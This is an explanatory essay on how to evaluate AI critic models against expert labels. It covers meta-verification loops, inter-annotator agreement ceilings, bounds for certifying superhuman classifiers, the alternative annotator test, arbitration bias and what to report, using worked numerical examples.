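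Repeated checks filter out many invented errors. Suppose the meta-verifier wrongly confirms a false complaint 20% of the time, and its checks are independent. A majority of five checks would then confirm the complaint only about 6% of the time. But a sound proof may receive many false complaints. If ten analyses each give it a 0 for an invented reason, the chance that a majority confirms at least one of those reasons is about 45%.

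This is why step 3 requires more than one valid analysis if the researchers want to be cautious. If it requires two, the sound proof wrongly gets a 0 about 11% of the time, remains unresolved about 34% of the time, and correctly gets a 1 about 55% of the time. However, repeated checks by one model are unlikely to be independent. If the meta-verifier always accepts a particular false complaint, repeating the check won't catch the error.

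The automatic procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they don't give a number.

The natural objection is that this is circular. If both models accept a popular but invalid shortcut, proofs that use it are labeled 1, and the next verifier learns from those labels to accept the shortcut too. One of the paper's results has this problem. The average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier supplied these ratings, and the researchers had trained the verifier to score well on them.

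Shao and colleagues reply that checking a named error is easier than finding one, so the meta-verifier can be more reliable than the verifier it checks. This is plausible, and OSVerify's results are consistent with it. The meta-verifier also first learned from analyses that experts had rated, so the loop started from human judgement.

The meta-verifier can catch invented errors but not missed ones, because it examines only the problems that the verifier reports. If every analysis misses a gap, the proof gets a 1. Writing more analyses helps only if the verifier has some chance of finding the gap each time.

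Outside the training loop, mathematicians assessed the final model's best proofs for 24 problems from three competitions and judged 20 of the problems fully solved. The proofs of those 20 had each passed all 64 automatic checks. This suggests that the labels taught the model something real about proofs, but it provides little evidence of how often individual flagged errors were real.

A few wrong labels may be tolerable in training data. They are more harmful as gold labels, especially when the critic is related to the models that produced the labels, because the critic would be marked correct for making the same mistakes as those models.

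### Experts who see AI critiques

A compromise is to let experts make the decision but show them what an AI critic found. This helps them find more errors. In Cecil and Freedman's study, an individual first-pass annotator found only 21% of the errors that the medical experts marked in their final labels, while GPT-5 found 71%. But GPT-5 missed errors that annotators caught, so the two together found more than either alone. Similarly, OpenAI's contractors downgraded more "flawless" answers when they had a critique, although selection may explain much of that difference.

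A critique can persuade experts even when it is wrong. The medical experts judged each section on their own, then read the comments from GPT-5 and the first annotators, and then revised their verdicts. Some reported an error only after reading the comments. They may have recognized a mistake they had overlooked or trusted a convincing but false comment. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge this risk, but their data can't show how often experts were misled.

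Showing experts a critic's explanations can greatly change its measured precision. Suppose 70 of a critic's 100 reports describe real errors. Experts who check the reports without the explanations accept 90% of the correct reports and 20% of the false ones, so the measured precision is 69%. With the explanations, they accept 97% of the correct reports and 40% of the false ones, and the measured precision rises to 80%. The explanations help the experts recognise real errors, but they move the measured precision further from the true value of 70%.

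A critic also gets an advantage if experts review its reports but not its rivals'. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again with the same settings, its precision and recall were both lower than in the original run. It was presumably just as good at finding errors the second time, so its scores probably fell because the experts had reviewed only the first run's reports. A new detector would face the same disadvantage, even if it were better than GPT-5.

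ProofBench's graders could also consult an AI-written judgement before choosing a score. If both graders read the same judgement, their agreement may partly reflect its influence, and AI graders that make similar judgements may score too well on the benchmark. The Open Proof Corpus tested for this kind of bias and found none, but its test could easily have missed a small one.

### A procedure that fits this evidence

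None of these procedures is reliable alone, but some of their parts work well together. A reasonable way to label a critic's reports is as follows:

1. Ask separately whether the error exists and whether it matters, and give written rules for deciding what matters. Otherwise, an expert who calls an error trivial and one who calls it imaginary may give the same "no".
2. Hide who or what wrote each report. Mix in reports from other critics and from people, along with some known to be false, such as complaints about a flaw that developers have already repaired. The false ones show how often experts accept a bad report.
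3. Have at least two experts record their verdicts and reasons before they see each other's answers or any other AI opinion. They have to read the report itself, but they don't need the critic's persuasive account of why it matters.
4. Let experts who disagree exchange reasons, but accept a reversal only if it rests on something the other expert can check, such as a failing test, a counterexample, a published theorem or a sentence in the task. Keep the original verdicts.
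5. Allow "undecided" as a final label, and report the critic's score as a range that covers both ways of resolving those items.
6. Publish every verdict and reason, including those that experts later changed.

For example, an expert who initially rejects CriticGPT's complaint about the `startswith` check in the file-access function should change their verdict after seeing the function open a file in `/safedir_old`.

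The read-mode complaint stays undecided because nothing in the task settles it. If the experts reject the third complaint, they should report CriticGPT's precision on this program as a range from one third to two thirds.

Forcing the experts to agree through discussion would have hidden the uncertainty that this range shows, even though a single number would be more satisfying. With the raw verdicts, a programmer who needs to save files can count the read-mode complaint as a real error and calculate the score that applies to them.

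## Can a critic be shown to be better than the experts who judge it?

Yes. The stronger evidence comes from having the critic and an expert judge the same items, and having someone else settle the cases where they differ. Showing that the critic agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other isn't enough, because a critic can do that while being no better than they are.

### Agreement as an upper limit

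Researchers in language processing long assumed that no system could score higher than the rate at which human annotators agree. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, found six papers that make this claim explicitly, none of which cites a source for it. A professional literature search service couldn't find a source either. It did find six papers describing 20 systems that had scored above the annotators' agreement. The median agreement was 0.75, and the median system score was 0.84.

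The 20 systems don't show how often this happens, because the service was looking for such cases. But a strict upper limit allows no exceptions, so even a few are enough to refute it.

One of the six papers claims, more carefully, that agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance". Noisy labels do limit what a measurement can show, but that limit differs from the agreement rate. As calculated earlier, a perfect critic can score 85% against one expert when experts agree on only 75% of items.

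Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show how a model can exceed the rate at which annotators agree. They gave each item a number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Two simulated annotators each said "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so they were nearly certain about extreme items and close to guessing when x was near zero. The researchers trained a simple model on 1,000 items, half labelled by each annotator, and compared it with both annotators on 100 new items.

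Over 100 repetitions, the model's average kappa with an annotator was about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16. Since "yes" and "no" were equally common, this means the model agreed with an annotator on about 68% of items, and the annotators agreed with each other on about 58%.

The model agreed with each annotator more often than the annotators agreed with each other because it was consistent. When x is 0.4, each annotator says "yes" about 60% of the time, so the two agree on 52% of such items. The model always outputs "yes" for these items, so it matches each annotator 60% of the time.

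Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They varied how random the annotators were, gave them different thresholds for saying "yes", let them use information the model lacked, and sometimes made the model's choices random. The annotators agreed with each other more than with the model in only 8 of 54 combinations. In all eight, the model lacked information that the annotators used, and in seven its choices were also random. A critic could lack information that the experts use if it reviews a function without seeing the rest of the program.

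### Beating the agreement rate without better judgement

The simulation measures how well the model predicts annotators, which is different from being right. Suppose each expert is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, so two experts agree on 74.5% of items. At least three kinds of critic would beat that figure:

| Why the critic beats 74.5% | Its true accuracy | Its score |
|---|---|---|
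| It makes fewer mistakes than the experts | 95% | 81.5% against one expert |
| The labels are majority votes of three experts | 85% | 80.7% against the majority |
| It has learned to copy the expert who supplies the labels | 85% | 100% against that expert |

A critic has better judgement than the experts only if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. A critic that is no better than an individual expert can still agree with the experts' majority vote more often than with a single expert, because the majority is right more often.

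A critic can also benefit from a moderate standard. In the simulations, the model's advantage grew as the annotators' thresholds moved apart, because the model learned a compromise closer to each annotator than they were to each other. Expert B in the study of 60 code-review comments probably benefited in the same way, but that doesn't show that B was right more often.

*Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that may involve copying. Its models label recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal, and they reached 99.0% accuracy on a standard dataset. The best earlier accuracy was 89.8%, and other researchers had conjectured a ceiling near 90% because human experts agree about 90% of the time.

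The earlier plateau was probably due more to the models than to the labels. Models typically divided each recording into short windows, and one common method averaged the predictions for each window, so many normal minutes could outweigh an abnormal one. Zhu and colleagues trained a second model to combine the windows, which raised one system's accuracy from 85.3% to 99.0%.

One suggested explanation for how a model could exceed the usual agreement between experts is that it can learn to replicate the judgement of one rater or team, and a panel had labelled this dataset by consensus. But this explanation wasn't tested, and the labels may instead have been unusually clean. The dataset's curators had selected recordings for their relevance to the task, and report that the test labels in a later version all match the clinicians' reports. On a larger and less selective dataset, accuracy was about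 87%, near the top of the 82% to 88% agreement reported for experts.

Clinicians from another hospital could relabel the test recordings to help separate the two explanations. If the model has learned one panel's habits, its score should fall by more than the disagreement between the two groups of clinicians would explain. The same check would work for a critic trained on one company's reviewers.

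### A bound on how good the experts can be

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) proposes a way to show that a model is better than the average annotator without knowing the right answers. The method is to calculate the highest accuracy the average annotator could have and the lowest accuracy the model could have, then check whether the model's figure is higher.

Two experts agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate is at least the chance that both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that one expert is no less likely to be right when another is right. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs, including each expert paired with themselves, gives

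average expert accuracy ≤ √(mean pairwise agreement).

Three experts make nine ordered pairs, counting each expert paired with themselves. If different experts agree 75% of the time, six pairs have 75% agreement and the three self-pairs have 100%. The mean is 83.3%, so the experts' average accuracy can't exceed the square root of that, about 91%.

For the model, the lower bound is its ordinary score:

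critic's true accuracy ≥ share of gold labels it matches.

A critic that scores above 91% against the experts' majority labels is better than the average expert if, when the majority label is wrong, the critic is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. With yes-or-no verdicts, this means the critic must be right on at least half of the items where the majority label is wrong.

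The test is hard to pass. If the three experts are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each is right about 85% of the time. A critic would then need a true accuracy of about 97% to score above 91% against their majority. A critic with a true accuracy of 90% would be better than each expert but would score only 85%. If one of these experts supplied all the labels, even a perfect critic would fail, because it would match the labels only about 85% of the time.

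The test also needs a lot of data, because both bounds are estimates. Under the cautious formula that Xu and colleagues use for sampling error, certifying even a perfect critic with 95% confidence would take more than 5,000 items, each labelled by all three experts, which is far more than most studies of critics have.

Xu and colleagues applied their method to 10,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by five people according to how the sentences relate. The upper bound on the average person's accuracy was 90.4%, and one model scored 91.9%. Xu and colleagues report 99.99% confidence that the model was better than the average person.

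That confidence comes from an approximate bound of 87.9%, which leaves out the self-pairs. With the full bound of 90.4%, the same formula gives a confidence of only about 70%. The approximation improves as the number of annotators grows, but it isn't always a true upper bound. For example, if one expert never errs and another is right 75% of the time, they agree on 75% of items. The approximate bound is then 86.6%, which is below their average accuracy of 87.5%.

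### Do the assumptions hold for critiques?

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten people named the most common colour or shape in 100 pictures. Both assumptions held. People were right about the shape 54.2% of the time overall, but 58.6% when another person was right. When the majority was wrong about the shape, the weaker of two models was right 57.9% of the time and the stronger 89.5%.

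This is limited evidence about critics, because the models learned from computer-generated pictures and so had little chance to pick up the annotators' mistakes, whereas CriticGPT learned from contractors' ratings.

The 60 comments labelled for Pereira and colleagues allow a rough check of the assumption about experts. If the majority label, which always matched expert B's, was always right, then expert A was right about roughly 74% of all comments but only about 65% of those that expert C got right. In that case the assumption fails for A and C, perhaps because one was strict where the other was lenient.

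The full bound still holds in this case, because it is 88% and the experts' average accuracy would be 83%. Without the self-pairs, the bound is 81%, which is too low because it falls below that average. Researchers with only three experts should therefore use the full version.

To check the assumption about the critic, researchers need items with known answers, such as inserted bugs and complaints about bugs that developers have already fixed. They can then count how often the critic was right on the items that the experts got wrong. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of reliable labels for this purpose.

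This check is essential because a critic that copied the gold labels exactly would score 100% and be certified as better than the average expert, even though it would be no more accurate than the labels.

### Scoring the critic and the expert against the same people

Leave-one-out agreement is a more direct comparison. Researchers set aside one expert and measure how often that expert and the critic each match the remaining experts. They repeat this for every expert and average the results.

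The critic has to do the same job as the experts. A critic has already called its own reports real by submitting them, so researchers should give it a mixed list that includes other critics' reports and some known to be false.

Using different references for the critic and the expert can make equally good judges look unequal. Suppose three experts and a critic are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes. The critic matches the experts' majority 80.7% of the time, which looks better than the 74.5% agreement between two experts. But each expert matches that majority about 87% of the time, because their own vote counts toward it, and this makes the critic look worse. A leave-one-out comparison scores the critic and one expert against the other two experts, and both get 74.5%.

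Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged code-review comments for Pereira and colleagues. The published totals imply that it agreed with a single expert 57.2% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed on 65.6% of comments on average. The model was therefore about eight percentage points worse than an expert, but with 60 comments the margin of error is about ±13 points, so it could also have been as good as an expert or slightly better. It matched the majority of experts on 71.7% of comments, but that figure isn't comparable with the 65.6%, which measures agreement between individuals.

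Leave-one-out agreement makes the comparison fair, but it still measures agreement with experts rather than correctness. A critic could outscore the experts by applying a moderate standard or by sharing their misconceptions. If an expert's verdicts were used to train the critic, researchers should leave that expert out of the reference group.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test in 2025. Their alternative annotator test is meant to show whether a model can replace one of the human annotators:

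1. Set aside one expert and compare how well the expert and the model match the others on each item.
2. Count the model as the winner against that expert if it does well enough after an allowance, written ε, for the cost and effort of human annotation.
3. Repeat this for each expert, with a statistical correction that limits false wins.
4. Calculate the winning rate, the share of experts against whom the model won. The model passes if this is at least 50%.

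The allowance lets the model do somewhat worse than a person and still win, since it is cheaper and faster. Pereira and colleagues used the test to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could stand in for their experts:

| Allowance (ε) | Winning rate |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 0% |
| 0.3 | 67% (two of three experts) |
| 0.5 | 100% |

They conclude that the model can justifiably replace an individual expert once the cost of annotation is counted, if the allowance is at least 0.3. But they also say that labelling this difficult warrants an allowance of at least 0.2, and at 0.2 the model didn't beat any of the experts. The result therefore depends on the size of the allowance, which the data can't determine.

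With an allowance of 0.5, the model won against expert B even though it never did better than B on any of the 60 comments. B matched A and C better than the model did on 17 comments and equally well on the other 43. The model's results against A and C were closer. Across those two comparisons, it did better on 26 comments and worse on 29.

This may be good enough for choosing a cheap judge, but it isn't evidence that the model is better than the experts. The test also doesn't evaluate the critic that wrote the comments. To test that critic, researchers would have to ask it to label the same comments as the experts, and they would have to set the allowance to zero to show that it was better.

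### Setting the ceiling with one group and scoring with another

Another problem arises when researchers use the same verdicts to calculate the ceiling and to score the model. Inoshita (2026) addresses this problem in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*.

If 60% of all experts would accept a flagged error, a critic can match a randomly chosen expert at most 60% of the time on average. But a panel of three often leans one way by chance, and on average 76% of its members will be on the majority side. Researchers who use 76% as the ceiling will set it 16 points too high.

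Inoshita divides each item's annotators into two groups, calculates the ceiling from one group, and scores the model against the other. If the model beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, Inoshita treats this as a sign of a possible problem. The ceiling may be too low, test labels may have leaked into the training data, or the researchers may have calculated the ceiling and the score under different rules.

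The alarm is appropriate because even a perfect critic can't beat a correctly calculated ceiling of this kind, so a score above it means that something has gone wrong. When most experts are wrong about a bug, a critic that is right disagrees with most of them and loses credit. A critic can still be shown to be better than an expert if it scores higher than that expert when both are scored against the same people.

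Splitting the annotators leaves very few in each group. The main dataset in Inoshita's study, which records the emotions people saw in short texts, averages 3.41 annotators per item. With seven emotion categories, estimates of the unavoidable error rate ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the statistical method. The same model could therefore appear close to the highest achievable accuracy or far below it. Critic studies often have just two or three experts per item, so they would face the same uncertainty.

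### Re-examining only the disagreements

A critic looks more accurate than it is when an arbiter reviews only the cases where the critic and the expert disagree, even if the arbiter is perfect. This method saves expert time by accepting the label whenever the two agree.

Suppose the critic and the expert are each right about 85% of 10,000 yes-or-no items, and their mistakes are independent:

| | Items | How the critic is scored |
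|---|---|---|
| Both right | 7,225 | Correct |
| Only the critic right | 1,275 | Correct, after arbitration |
| Only the expert right | 1,275 | Wrong, after arbitration |
| Both wrong | 225 | Correct, because nobody checks |

The critic's measured accuracy is 87.25% because it gets credit for the 225 mistakes it shares with the expert. If they had shared 600 mistakes, its measured accuracy would have been 91%. Training a critic to imitate the expert would therefore tend to increase the bias.

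This affects recall too. In the study of medical answers described earlier, specialists reviewed the sections where people had disagreed and those that only GPT-5 had flagged. They had no reason to review a section where both the first annotators and GPT-5 had missed an error. GPT-5's reported recall of 71% leaves out those errors, so its true recall may be lower.

The remedy is to arbitrate a random sample of the agreements as well. The corrected accuracy is

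a = W + A × r,

where W is the share of all items on which the critic won the arbitration, A is the share on which it agreed with the expert, and r is the share of sampled agreements that the arbiter found to be right. In the example, W is 12.75%, A is 74.5% and r is about 97%, which gives 85%.

The sample must be large enough to estimate the critic's accuracy precisely. If the arbiter checks 100 agreements and finds three shared mistakes, the true rate of shared mistakes could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 8.5%, which would put the critic's accuracy between about 81% and 87%. Checking 300 agreements and finding nine shared mistakes would narrow the accuracy range to between about 83% and 86%.

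Arbitrating only the disagreements is enough to compare the critic with that expert. Shared mistakes raise both scores by the same amount, so they don't affect the difference between them. Suppose a critic that is right 90% of the time and an expert who is right 85% of the time judge 1,000 items. They disagree on about 220, and a perfect arbiter would side with the critic on 135 and with the expert on 85. The difference of 50 items is the critic's true advantage of five percentage points, and it is unlikely to be due to chance.

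This is probably the most practical way to show that a critic is better than an expert. An arbiter who makes mistakes narrows the measured gap but doesn't reverse it, as long as they are right more than half the time and equally reliable whichever side is correct. An arbiter who favours one side can reverse it. In this example, one who is right 60% of the time when the critic is correct and 90% of the time when the expert is correct would side with the critic on about 90 items and with the expert on about 130. The risk is lower if the arbiter doesn't know which verdict came from the critic and doesn't see a polished explanation from only one side. A test, a counterexample or a known fix can sometimes replace the arbiter. The result doesn't carry over to a different critic, because nobody has examined that critic's disagreements with the expert.

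### What to report

A useful report gives the critic's raw score, an expert's score on the same items, separate results for disputed items, and a range for the critic's true accuracy. Suppose three experts and a critic judge whether 400 flagged errors are real. The experts all agree on 260 and split on 140.

The critic matches the majority on 328 items, so its raw score is 82%. It matches 90% of the unanimous verdicts but only 67% of the split ones. The report should show both figures and the number of items in each group, because the overall score depends on how often the experts agree.

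In the leave-one-out comparison, the critic agrees with a single expert 78% of the time, and the experts agree with each other about 77% of the time, so the critic is roughly level with the experts. Comparing the critic's raw score of 82% with the 77% would wrongly make it look clearly better.

If a critic's raw score is m and a fraction e of the gold labels is wrong, its true accuracy must lie between m − e and m + e. It is m − e if the critic shares every label error and m + e if it shares none.

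| Assumed label error rate | True accuracy if mistakes are independent | Lowest to highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% to 87% |
| 10% | 90% | 72% to 92% |
| 15% | 96% | 67% to 97% |

If the three experts are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, their agreement implies a label error rate of about 5%. Shared misconceptions would raise this rate, so the report should also include higher rates unless the researchers have checked some labels against known answers. It should also state whether any of the experts helped train the critic, because if one did, the column for independent mistakes is probably too optimistic.
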